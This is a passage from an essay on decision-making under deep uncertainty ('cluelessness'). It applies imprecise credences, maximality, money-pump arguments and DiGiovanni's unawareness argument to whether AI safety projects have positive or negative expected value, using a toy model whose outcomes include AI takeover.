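This is strong evidence that people in the race think it makes caution harder. It is also some evidence that attention helps, because the proposal came after a frightening incident and a White House accord in which companies agreed to develop safety standards. Amodei now wants laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. But Altman and Brockman also say that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin points out that they don't specify in their post where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

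Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, even though it has its own alignment problems.

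Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, so the next model might be far stronger than the last once the limit rose. This is the overhang argument again, applied to a deliberate slowdown by the whole industry, and anyone who thinks it excuses RLHF should take it seriously here as well. An important difference is that under Pachocki's plan the limit rises only after companies have become better at monitoring their models, so stronger safeguards would at least be in place when the jump came. Leaving RLHF alone in 2018 would not have required any such improvement before capabilities jumped.

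## When an expected value has no sign

In the simple model of speed and risk, one safety project's estimated effect ranges from −0.006 to +0.018 percentage points of risk reduction, and the team still has to decide whether to go ahead.

### Settling on a number

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the team to settle on a probability, even if it is a guess, and act on the sign of the expected value, however small the margin. Suppose the team thinks one of two accounts of AI progress is right. On the favourable account the project lowers the risk by 0.018 points, and on the unfavourable one it raises it by 0.006. If w is the probability of the favourable account, the expected value of the project is

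0.018w − 0.006(1 − w) = 0.024w − 0.006

which is zero when w is 25%. A team that settles on 26% gets +0.00024 and should go ahead, and a team that settles on 24% gets −0.00024 and should not. The margin looks negligible, but it is about one chance in 400,000 of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that is some 20,000 lives in expectation, so an orthodox Bayesian has good reason not to ignore it.

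But nothing in the evidence favours 26% over 24%. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) calls it naive to think that expected value resolves cluelessness. Maximising expected value requires probabilities, and he thinks the evidence is often too poor to support exact ones.

### Beliefs without a single probability

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if the chance of black is below one third and the second only if it is above one third. These people may be irrational, or they may believe only that the chance of black lies somewhere between 0 and two thirds, and have no grounds for a more precise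 estimate.

Imprecise credences represent such a belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function assigns definite probabilities and so gives each option a definite expected value. Weighting the functions by plausibility and averaging them would produce a single number again. Defenders of imprecision decline to do this because they think the evidence supports the weights no better than it supported the original number.

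They then need a new rule for choosing. Under maximality, option A is better than option B only if A has the higher expected value under every function in the set. An option is permissible if no alternative is better than it. If A has the higher expected value under some functions and B under others, neither is better, and they aren't equally good either, since that would require equal expected values under every function.

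### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen uses maximality to compare the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bednets, with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the choice is easy, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that saving a life is better only if all else is equal.

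His argument rests on five premises:

1. The donor wants only to do the most good, counted impartially and over all of time.
2. On any reasonable view of the probabilities, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects.
3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational donor will have imprecise credences.
4. The donor's set of functions is wide enough to include at least one under which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
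5. Maximality is the right rule for such a donor.

The donor therefore need not prefer the nets. They need not prefer Make-A-Wish either, since the nets do better under other functions in the set.

In support of the second premise, Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If giving out nets changes that risk even slightly, the effect could outweigh the lives the nets save directly. For the third premise, he shows that it is hard to tell even whether the nets make the population larger. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall by as much as deaths, while others find that births fall by less. The studies use different methods, each with weaknesses. A larger population might also produce more inventions, which could make extinction either more or less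 likely.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and Mogensen admits that he can't prove it. Not knowing the chances doesn't always make a rational belief imprecise. He borrows an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn. Each coin has a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey, another is equally biased towards black. The drawn coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, yet one's credence in grey should be exactly one half. Nobody has a complete theory of how wide the set should be in cases without this symmetry, so Mogensen relies on the intuition that it must be very wide in the case he is arguing about.

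He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is correct. He is even inclined to believe effective altruists' usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

Mogensen expects efforts aimed directly at the far future, such as warning people about AI, to face the same problem, because there is so little evidence that they work. The fourth premise is arguably easier to defend for AI safety projects than for bednets. Well-informed people already disagree about whether faster AI progress this decade makes a catastrophe more or less likely, so the premise doesn't depend on what happens centuries from now. But disagreement between people doesn't prove that any one of them should have imprecise credences, because an orthodox Bayesian can take everyone's views into account and still settle on a precise credence,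 such as 30%.

### The project under maximality

If each number from −0.006 to +0.018 is the safety project's expected value under one of the functions, and not doing the project has a value of 0, then the project is better than nothing under some functions and worse under others. Under maximality, neither option is therefore better, and the team may do either.

Suppose the project also has a sure benefit of 0.001, perhaps because it fixes a known bug in software that many companies use to monitor their models. The range becomes −0.005 to +0.019, which still includes zero. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It distinguishes the case from a tie, in which any sure benefit, however small, would make the project better than doing nothing. Here a sure benefit would have to exceed 0.006 to make the project better, and a sure cost would have to exceed 0.018 to make it worse.

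The same pattern appears in decisions that don't involve probability. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and another $1,000 in salary wouldn't change that, so the two lives can't have been exactly equal. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which assumptions about rational choice this inference requires. They conclude that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and that if they are, the problem is for people who think the options can always be ranked.

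The sweetened project is better than the original by 0.001 under every function, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. A team that can't tell whether to do a project may therefore be able to tell which version to do. Options with overlapping ranges are comparable whenever the same one is better under every function, so the team has to compare them function by function, not just by the ends of their ranges.

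### What other rules recommend

Maximality is one of several rules for people with imprecise credences, and the others give quite different advice about the original project.

| Rule | Verdict on a range of −0.006 to +0.018 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either choice is permissible | Being better requires being better under every function |
| Midpoint of the range (+0.006) | Do it | The two ends deserve equal weight |
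| Γ-maxmin, which compares the lowest expected values | Don't do it, if doing nothing counts as 0 | The most pessimistic estimate should decide |
| Restrictive rule | Neither choice is permissible | A permissible option must be best under every function |
| Supervaluational rule | No determinate answer | If the functions disagree, so does the truth about what is permissible |

Averaging the ends of the range as a compromise brings back the precision that the team was trying to avoid. The result also depends on those ends, which usually have the least evidence behind them. In the model, the low end comes from a guess that each week of speed-up adds 0.002 points of risk. If the team extended that guess to 0.005, the low end would fall to −0.030 and the midpoint to −0.006. This would reverse the advice, even though the team had learned only that it should be less certain.

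Γ-maxmin (gamma-maxmin) is appealingly cautious, but Mogensen thinks rationality can at most permit such pessimism, not require it. Its verdict also depends on how one measures the options. Suppose the total risk is 10% on the account under which the project does harm and 20% on the account under which it helps. If the options are measured by total risk, the worst case is 20% for doing nothing and 19.982% for the project, so the rule now favours the project. This can't happen under maximality, because it compares the options under one account of the world at a time.

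Greaves proposed the restrictive and supervaluational rules to explain why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Maximality doesn't explain this well, because it gives both options the same status, as it would if they were equally good. The restrictive rule makes the choice a moral dilemma, but neither option need involve anything abhorrent, such as killing or cruelty. She finds the supervaluational rule the most promising. Under that rule, the team wants to do what is permissible, but there is no determinate fact about what that is. This may well describe how the team feels, but it doesn't tell them which option to choose.

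With more than two options, maximality can be too permissive. Suppose the team could also share its work with only a few companies, with an effect of +0.005 on the favourable account and −0.002 on the unfavourable one. Publishing widely is better on the favourable account (+0.018), and doing nothing is better on the unfavourable one (0). Sharing with a few companies isn't the best option at any value of w, but maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it on both accounts. Mogensen discusses a "liberal rule" that would exclude it, which requires an option to be best under at least one function.

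The liberal rule might also exclude doing nothing. Mogensen points out that if nets do harm by making the population too large, then supporting family planning is probably better than granting a wish. Similarly, if a safety paper does harm by making companies race, then work that eases the competition is probably better than doing nothing. This holds only if such work is reliable, and Mogensen doubts that we can assume this even for family planning.

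### Discomfort and forced choice

Some critics think that refusing to name a number is just squeamishness. Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety researcher, imagines someone forced at gunpoint to pick an exact minute. He agrees that this is uncomfortable and demands more precision than anyone has, but thinks the person should still choose as well as they can. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, quotes him and replies that an exact number is objectionable because it is arbitrary, not because it is difficult or unpleasant to choose. This is a good reply when the arbitrary choice determines the recommendation. If the reasonable values of w run from 0 to 100%, the recommendation depends on picking 26% rather than 24%. If they all lay between 60% and 80%, picking 70% would be equally arbitrary but harmless, since the project would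 have a positive expected value throughout that range.

Soares's story also raises the objection that one has to choose anyway, so there must be an underlying ranking of the options. DiGiovanni accepts that one has to choose. But if a team flips a coin and publishes, its choice doesn't reveal a ranking or give it any reason to think that publishing has better consequences. The team may also have other kinds of reasons, such as a promise to a funder or a rule against deceiving people, which can guide it even when the total consequences can't.

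Another defence of exact numbers is that they work better in practice. DiGiovanni quotes Gregory Lewis, who thinks that people like us make better decisions by settling on a number and maximising expected value than by using imprecise approaches. DiGiovanni finds this circular, because judging one set of decisions better on average already requires a precise weighting of the problems people face. That seems a little hasty, because forecasts of elections and wars can be scored. If rounding the probabilities made the scores worse, that would be evidence for precision, but only for questions that resolve within a few years. A team could reasonably use an exact forecast of how many companies will adopt its method and still have no exact probability that adoption makes a catastrophe less likely.

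### Losing out through a series of trades

Gustafsson objects that incomplete preferences can lead someone into a series of choices that leaves them worse off without gaining anything in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a person who starts with A, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A.

The AI team could do this by itself. It starts with its method secret, which is worth 0, and maximality permits it to submit a paper. Before the paper appears, the team reconsiders. Withdrawing would waste some staff time, a certain loss of 0.001. Compared with withdrawing, publishing is worth between −0.005 and +0.019, so maximality permits withdrawing too. The team withdraws and keeps its method secret, but is 0.001 worse off than if it had never submitted the paper.

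Gustafsson grants that nothing forces the team to do this. But he argues that the whole sequence is irrational, so at least one of the choices in it must be. It can't be the withdrawal, because by then the team can no longer keep quiet for free, and he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still open, an assumption he calls decision-tree separability. So the irrational choice must be submitting the paper. Whether submitting is rational can't depend on what the team will do later, so submitting is irrational even if the team would have gone on to publish, and even though it has no reason to think that publishing is worse than keeping quiet.

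People who accept incomplete preferences usually reject separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that separability amounts to assuming the agent has no memory. A team that remembers its earlier options can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than what it has already turned down. The policy rules out withdrawing, but the team doesn't consider this a loss because it doesn't think withdrawing is better than publishing.

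Gustafsson thinks this makes the team's choice depend on a sunk cost. But people who commit the sunk-cost fallacy normally pass up something they would prefer, and the team does not. DiGiovanni thinks separability is far less plausible than the case for incomparability it is supposed to defeat, and that seems right at least for this example.

The philosopher Adam Elga describes a similar case, which Mogensen counts against maximality. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Another wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both wins $5 for certain. If the claim has probability p, the bets have expected values of 15 − 25p and 25p − 10 dollars, and each is negative for some values of p in the range. Maximality therefore permits the person to turn down each bet as it is offered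 and so forgo the certain $5. Someone with a single probability for the claim would always take at least one of the bets.

Both cases show that applying maximality to each choice separately is not enough. Applied to whole plans, it forbids submitting and then withdrawing, or refusing both bets, because another plan does better under every function. Gustafsson's argument does at least show that defenders of incomplete preferences need to say whether people can stick to a plan when they reach its last step. For funders, the bets also suggest that two safety projects could be clearly good as a pair even if the expected value of each has no sign, as long as each does well on the accounts where the other does badly.

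### Two envelopes and a coin

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a problem about people who have no preference between two options and still have none when one is made slightly better. Suppose the team has sealed an instruction to publish in one envelope and an instruction to keep quiet in another, and a fair coin decided which went on the left. Someone then attaches a sure benefit of 0.001 to the left envelope, and the team must open one envelope and follow its instruction.

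Taking the left envelope looks obviously right, because both envelopes offer an even chance of each instruction and the left one has a bonus. But if the team learned how the coin had landed, it would no longer prefer the left envelope. It would be comparing publishing plus 0.001 with keeping quiet, or keeping quiet plus 0.001 with publishing, and it can't rank either pair. Under a plausible principle of deference, the team should adopt the attitude it knows it would have if it were better informed, so it should have no preference now.

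Under maximality the team takes the left envelope, because the left is ahead by 0.001 under every function. But the team knows it would lose this preference on learning a single fact, whatever that fact turned out to be. This seems a real drawback of imprecision, since someone with a single probability for everything never gets into this position. The result is odd, but it doesn't make the team take an option that is worse under any of its functions.

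In a related puzzle from Tarsney and colleagues, an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable for both Ann and Ben, and a fair coin decides how they will live.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, in a slightly better version of the artist's life | Both bankers |

Lottery 2 gives each of them an even chance of the improved artist's life or the banker's. That is better for each of them than Lottery 1, so Lottery 2 seems better overall. But every possible result of Lottery 2 is incomparable with every possible result of Lottery 1, and it is hard to see how one lottery can be better than another if none of its possible results is better than any of the other's. The contradiction disappears if every pair of lives is comparable.

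Of the three philosophers, only Spears takes this as a reason to give up incomparability. Lederman instead rejects the principle that a better lottery must have some better possible result, and Tarsney rejects the principle that a prospect that is better for each person is better overall. They note that the two principles can also conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every outcome can be ranked, so we may have to reject one of the principles even if we give up incomparability.

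The puzzle is also less of a problem for the AI team than for someone like Patricia, because the team knows that fewer catastrophes are better and lacks only probabilities. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle for people who think of incomparability as indecision between complete rankings. It requires that, on every such ranking, a better lottery has some result that beats some result of the other, but it can be a different result on each ranking. Lottery 2 meets this requirement. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two improved artists are better than one of each, and if the banker's life is better, two bankers are. Maximality already works this way, since each function in the set ranks all the options completely.

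DiGiovanni objects that all arguments of this kind show that complete preferences would be convenient, but not which option has the better expected consequences. A team convinced that it must prefer either publishing or silence would still have to find out which to prefer.

### Precise but fragile beliefs

Some effective altruists think complex cluelessness is only credal fragility, meaning that people do have a single probability for each claim, but it would move a lot if they investigated further. Suppose the team's w is 50% and the project's expected value is +0.006. A month of research would move w to either 10% or 90%, which are equally likely. At 10% the expected value is −0.0036 and the team would drop the project. At 90% it is +0.0156 and the team would go ahead. Waiting therefore has an expected value of half of 0.0156, or 0.0078, which is 0.0018 more than going ahead today. If the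 research could move w only to 45% or 55%, the team would go ahead either way and would gain nothing by waiting.

Fragility is different from imprecision, though it explains much of what people say about cluelessness, including the feeling that one ought to investigate before acting. It also gives definite advice about when to stop investigating. If a coin has already landed under a cup, the probability of heads is exactly one half, and one glance will change it to 0 or 1. That belief is about as fragile as a belief can be, yet adding a dollar to the payoff for heads would be enough to settle which side to back. Imprecise beliefs can also be stable. A team may have no grounds for any particular estimate of how its paper will affect the risk of catastrophe over the next century, even if no research that anyone could do this year would change its view.

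Lewis thinks such a number can still be informative. People's guesses about hard geopolitical questions are better than chance, so their guesses about which actions do more good probably are too. DiGiovanni replies that this evidence is weak, and that it is unclear how to weigh it against possible bias in which hypotheses occur to people, let alone against outcomes nobody has thought of. If the team can name an observation that would move w across 25%, such as whether rivals cut short their safety tests after the last paper of this kind, its belief is fragile and it should check. If it can't, its 26% may be a better guess than 24%, but the team has no way to tell.

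## Consequences nobody has thought of yet

Every estimate of the safety project so far, including the range from −0.006 to +0.018, covers only effects that somebody has thought of. The project's largest effects may be ones nobody has thought of. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) imagine a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to do the most good for later generations. That person might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering what science could do.

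In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that AI safety work is in a similar position today. He uses "unawareness" to cover both outcomes that people haven't conceived of at all and outcomes they have conceived of only roughly, such as "AI takes over". He thinks this unawareness makes it indeterminate whether the expected value of safety projects is positive or negative.

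### Three premises

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary breaks the argument into three premises about what it takes to prefer option A to option B on impartial grounds. Impartial grounds give weight to everyone's welfare, no matter where or when they live.

1. The normative premise: a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks sensible.
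2. The conceptual premise: someone whose picture of the consequences is coarse enough has no such reason. They should neither assign A and B exact expected values nor force themselves to guess which is higher.
3. The empirical premise: everyone's picture of the consequences is in fact that coarse, whichever two options they compare.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. This doesn't favour doing nothing, since nobody can rank inaction against the other options either.

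The conclusion is extremely broad. When a reader asked how often people are in this position, DiGiovanni answered that at present it is "probably" true of any two actions. A project with a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.001 would be a counterexample, because it is better than the same project without that benefit under every probability function. He can reply that real improvements also have unforeseen effects. But a team deciding whether to publish only needs to know whether the empirical premise is true of that choice, and it could be true there even if it is false of other choices.

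Greaves and MacAskill object to the second premise. They argue that unawareness is just more uncertainty, and that people who lack information can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least describe the outcomes they are trading off. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug will cure a patient or give her a rash can still say how much worse the rash would be. But someone who doesn't know what an AI takeover would involve can't say how bad it would be, even if they have a good estimate of its probability.

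DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the first premise and about the ban on best guesses. He expects disputes about the third premise to depend partly on intuitions that are hard to explain. But the third is the only one of the three that evidence about AI safety could support or undermine.

### Coarse descriptions

To show how unawareness affects an expected value, DiGiovanni starts with a list of hypotheses, his word for broad descriptions of how the future might go. He adds a catch-all for every possibility the list leaves out, then sketches some more specific versions of each hypothesis and gives each version a value. Because nobody can say exactly how probable the versions are, he uses a set of probability functions and compares options by maximality.

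An AI that takes over might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Suppose the first outcome is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The expected value of a takeover is then 0.2 if their probabilities are 80% and 20%, and 0.8 if the probabilities are reversed. Both sets of probabilities fit the description "AI takes over", and the evidence may not favour either.

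Dividing the future more finely helps less than one might hope. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Each category still contains many futures, so it needs its own small catch-all. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have feelings. Even if we knew that such feelings would be hard to detect, that most people wanted tight control over AI, and that misaligned AIs would cooperate more with people who treated them well, we wouldn't know how much more the AIs would cooperate. The campaign might prevent atrocities against AIs, or it might weaken the controls on dangerous ones.

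### A biased list

The catch-all is harder still, because the only evidence about it comes from what people have already noticed. Suppose a supporter of a campaign for digital minds learns that it could help a misaligned AI win public sympathy and take over. Whether this should make her more pessimistic about the considerations she hasn't thought of yet depends on how likely she was to come across such a worry if those considerations were mostly bad, and how likely she was to come across it if they were mostly good. She has no obvious way to estimate either probability.

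People also don't come across considerations at random. DiGiovanni suggests that a bias towards action could bring a project's benefits to mind more easily, and excessive caution its dangers. What people think of also depends on their interests, whom they talk to and what the founders of their community happened to care about.

Even a moderate bias in which considerations the AI team notices could matter. Suppose the team has thought of ten equally important considerations, seven for publishing and three against. If these are a random sample, most of the considerations it has missed probably favour publishing too. But if the team was three times as likely to notice a consideration in favour as one against, there are only about 2.3 considerations in favour (seven divided by three) for every three against. About 56% of all the considerations, noticed and unnoticed, would then be against publishing.

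Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, saw this as good news because if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests biases in several directions and doesn't show how they balance. He rejects the idea that unknown effects cancel out for the same reason. The team could correct for a known bias of three to one, but it may not know whether enthusiasm or fear of doing harm has distorted its list more.

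### Is the target worth hitting, and will the project hit it?

DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two conditions that together would make a project net positive. A project has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would move the target that way without doing enough harm elsewhere to outweigh the benefit.

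Most of the argument about RLHF concerns implementation. Christiano and Habryka disagree about how far the research sped up AI, but both want to prevent an AI catastrophe. DiGiovanni also questions that goal. He thinks it is unclear whether a universe colonised by humans would be better than one colonised by AIs that had taken power from them, because each description covers many different futures. The AIs might have rich and happy lives, and the humans might be cruel.

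A project's side effects include changes to what other people do. Suppose a project is worth +1 on each of two accounts of how AI will develop, so it is better than doing nothing. A rival group has a plan worth −5 on the first account and +10 on the second. If the project hires the people the rival group needs, the group drops its plan. The project is then worth +6 on the first account, because it has prevented harm, but −9 on the second, because it has prevented a benefit. DiGiovanni makes the same point more abstractly, saying that if a good project prevents something that can't be called good or bad overall, the project itself can end up in the same position.

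### A model made of wild guesses

To test the two conditions together, DiGiovanni models a technical project meant to make an AI takeover less likely. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes. For each outcome X, Δp(X) is the amount by which the project changes its probability, and V(X) is its value. The net effect of the project is

Σ Δp(X) × V(X)

with the sum running over all four outcomes. The changes in probability must add up to zero.

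| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that have taken power lock in their values and colonise space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans do so | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do so | whatever makes the total zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He then picks numbers from these ranges. Each cell below multiplies the change in an outcome's probability by its value.

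| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |

In case 1a, the four terms are −0.0140, +0.0200, −0.0002 and 0. Case 1b changes only the value of a benevolent human future, from 2.0 to 0.2. The project still makes a takeover two percentage points less likely, but its net effect is now negative, which is a failure of outcome robustness.

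DiGiovanni presents this pair as a question of whether benevolent humans are better or worse than rogue AIs, but with these numbers the benevolent future would have to be about twice as good as the rogue one for the net effect to reach zero (1.42 compared with 0.7). This is because only half of the probability taken from the rogue outcome goes to benevolent humans. Nearly all the rest goes to "other", which is worth nothing in these two cases.

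In both cases, the project moves probability from the rogue outcome to the other three. Anyone who considers an AI takeover the worst of the four, which is not an unusual view, would therefore get a positive result however they rank the other three. They would not have to worry about outcome robustness here, but they would still have to worry about implementation.

In the second pair, the project fails at implementation. It makes a takeover half a percentage point less likely in case 2a and half a point more likely in case 2b. A takeover is worth 0 in both cases, so making it more likely does harm only by making better outcomes less likely. "Other" is worth 0.5 here, and its probability falls by one point in case 2a and two points in case 2b. In DiGiovanni's third pair, the project reduces the risk of a takeover by the same amount in both cases, but in the second case more of that probability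 goes to "other" and less to benevolent humans. The net effect falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003.

DiGiovanni calls the ranges "wild guesses" and says he made up the exact numbers, so the model is no evidence either way about the project. It does show that anyone who can't rule out either case in a pair can't say whether the project is good or bad. It also shows what evidence they would need to be able to say. For example, if the other numbers are as in the first pair, they would need evidence that the value of a benevolent human future is above 1.42, where DiGiovanni's range is 0.2 to 2.

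Taking the midpoint of every range gives a net effect of about +0.0019, but DiGiovanni made up the ranges, so there is no special reason to trust their midpoints.

A more promising criticism is that the model allows too many combinations. DiGiovanni assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the outcomes vary independently, so the model can pair a rogue future worth 0.7 with a benevolent human one worth only 0.2. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, and whatever made benevolent humans waste the universe might make AIs waste it too. Ruling out such combinations would narrow the range of results. That might help the project in case 1b, but it would do little in case 2b, where the project backfires.

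### Which probabilities count as reasonable

The model leaves open whether the project's expected value is positive or negative only if the unfavourable numbers are reasonable, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that they are. They deny that any reasonable set of probability functions contains even one on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation, or one life per $100,000. Bednets save a life for about $3,000, which is more than thirty times as many lives per dollar, so Greaves and MacAskill are ruling out mildly disappointing results as well as harmful ones.

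DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how easily safety work can backfire. The history of the field supports him, at least for individual projects. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI to reduce AI risk, but one could reasonably think the grant raised it. Greaves and MacAskill may have meant efforts to reduce AI risk in general, which could do good overall even if some of them do harm. That gives a team little reassurance about publishing a particular paper.

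Neither side has a rule for which functions belong in the set. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, RobertJones pressed DiGiovanni on this in a question posted on behalf of the AI model Claude. RobertJones cited Joyce's urn of biased coins, where symmetry makes one half the only rational credence, and asked why symmetry doesn't also exclude functions on which a project's unknown effects are mostly bad.

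DiGiovanni answered that nobody, including orthodox Bayesians, has a complete standard for setting credences. He tries to settle on one probability function and, when the choice among several seems arbitrary, includes them all. He also thinks people can have general reasons to expect the unknown effects to be lopsided, such as biases in how they discover considerations, without having any particular unknown effect in mind.

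A follow-up question raised what may be the weakest point in this reply. People have already thought of biases in discovery, so it should be possible to ask how much difference they could make. In the example of the ten considerations, a bias of more than seven to three was enough to reverse the balance. If nine of the ten had favoured publishing, the bias would have had to exceed nine to one. If there is some limit to how biased people are, a project with a very strong case could keep its sign. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore most convincing for projects whose known effects are fairly evenly balanced, as they are for much of the work discussed here. To extend it to every choice, he also needs the unknown considerations to be so much weightier than the known ones that we learn little even from a lopsided list.

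### Ngo and the lessons of failure

Richard Ngo believes that much of the AI safety movement's work has backfired, but he disagrees with DiGiovanni because he thinks that ordinary decisions face the same obstacles. Nobody can model all the consequences of a career or a marriage, and everyone overlooks things, yet people aren't clueless about how to live. Some have even had to make decisions in unprecedented circumstances, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s.

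In his summary, DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree but that there is a principled threshold. Options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache understands roughly what it will do, and millions of people have taken one before. People trying to improve the whole future have no such precedent and understand the mechanisms much less well. DiGiovanni also thinks they have more often discovered considerations that reverse their conclusions. He isn't sure that even the emigrants had good grounds for their choice, if they cared about its effects over a long enough period.

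Ngo also defends instincts that people can't fully explain. A thousand years ago, nobody understood why humans had evolved a disgust for certain foods, but it was reasonable to trust the feeling. He thinks the same goes for an instinct towards honesty, which helps people cooperate and so probably helps humanity avoid internal conflict. DiGiovanni accepts that evolution tested such instincts, but only on how well they helped individuals and small groups get by, and nothing comparable has tested how they affect the far future.

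In his best argument, Ngo compares the movement to an adolescent learning a great deal from its collisions with the world, and suggests that the lessons may matter more than the damage. DiGiovanni asks why the lessons are more likely to matter most than the damage already done. If Christiano is right about the risk over the next three years, the movement may not have long to use those lessons.

A computer simulation helps to separate the two positions. *The Learning Trap*, an essay from the debate over DiGiovanni's argument, compares three artificial agents. One has exact probabilities. The other two share the same imprecise probabilities, but when their options are incomparable, one sticks with the status quo and the other picks freely. In environments with feedback, the agent that stuck with the status quo never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. The one that picked freely did as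 well as the agent with exact probabilities. In single decisions without feedback, though, best guesses did no better than coin flips.

How much Ngo's argument helps depends on what feedback safety work gets. A team can find out within a year or two whether other companies adopted its method and whether rivals cut short their safety tests, and these lessons could improve its next project. But it will get no feedback on whether the universe is better off a million years later, or on what a prevented catastrophe would have led to. The simulation also doesn't support the idea that a clueless team should do nothing, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it should.

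Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether a theory of society and politics about as good as twentieth-century economics would end our cluelessness about founding AI safety movements. DiGiovanni said no, because making the far future better is too different from anything the theory would have been tested on. In the question-and-answer session, Ben West asked about an equally good theory specifically about movements that try to shape transformative technologies. DiGiovanni suspected that we would still be clueless, but he wasn't sure because he couldn't picture what "comparably good" would mean.

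That makes the empirical premise hard to test. DiGiovanni thinks that enough evidence and better models could in principle end our cluelessness. He guesses that people are already getting slightly better at predicting the long term, partly because rapid progress in AI reveals more about the forces that will shape it. If cluelessness is a matter of degree and is slowly declining, some projects may already be past his threshold, but he has offered no practical way to tell which ones.

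### Have conclusions really reversed before?

DiGiovanni also argues that people trying to improve the world on a large scale should expect to discover more considerations that seem to turn good projects into bad ones, because they have done so repeatedly in the past. Early warnings about advanced AI, one of his examples, presumably looked good at the time but may have encouraged some of the people who heard them to build it.

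West asked for the clearest case he knew of, ideally one in which people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. West didn't think the AI warnings qualified, because he guessed that most of the people involved had always thought they might be doing harm.

DiGiovanni gave the example of the small animal replacement problem. Many people who care about animals thought it was clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. But some people who give up beef eat more chicken instead, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. He guessed that many campaigners now think their old advice did harm. He also thought West's standard was too strict, because if a discovery changes someone's view from "probably good, but very uncertain" to "probably bad, but very uncertain", that is some evidence that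 the first view wasn't reliable.

West was not persuaded. He remembered discussing the chicken problem at one of his first effective altruism conferences, and thought he had first read about it in a 2007 post. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea. In 2015 someone told West that MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was doing net harm for this reason. On this view, people knew about the risks but misjudged their size. West added that effective altruists used to expect to discover new causes and crucial considerations but now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, though he admitted that they might just be bad at looking for new ones.

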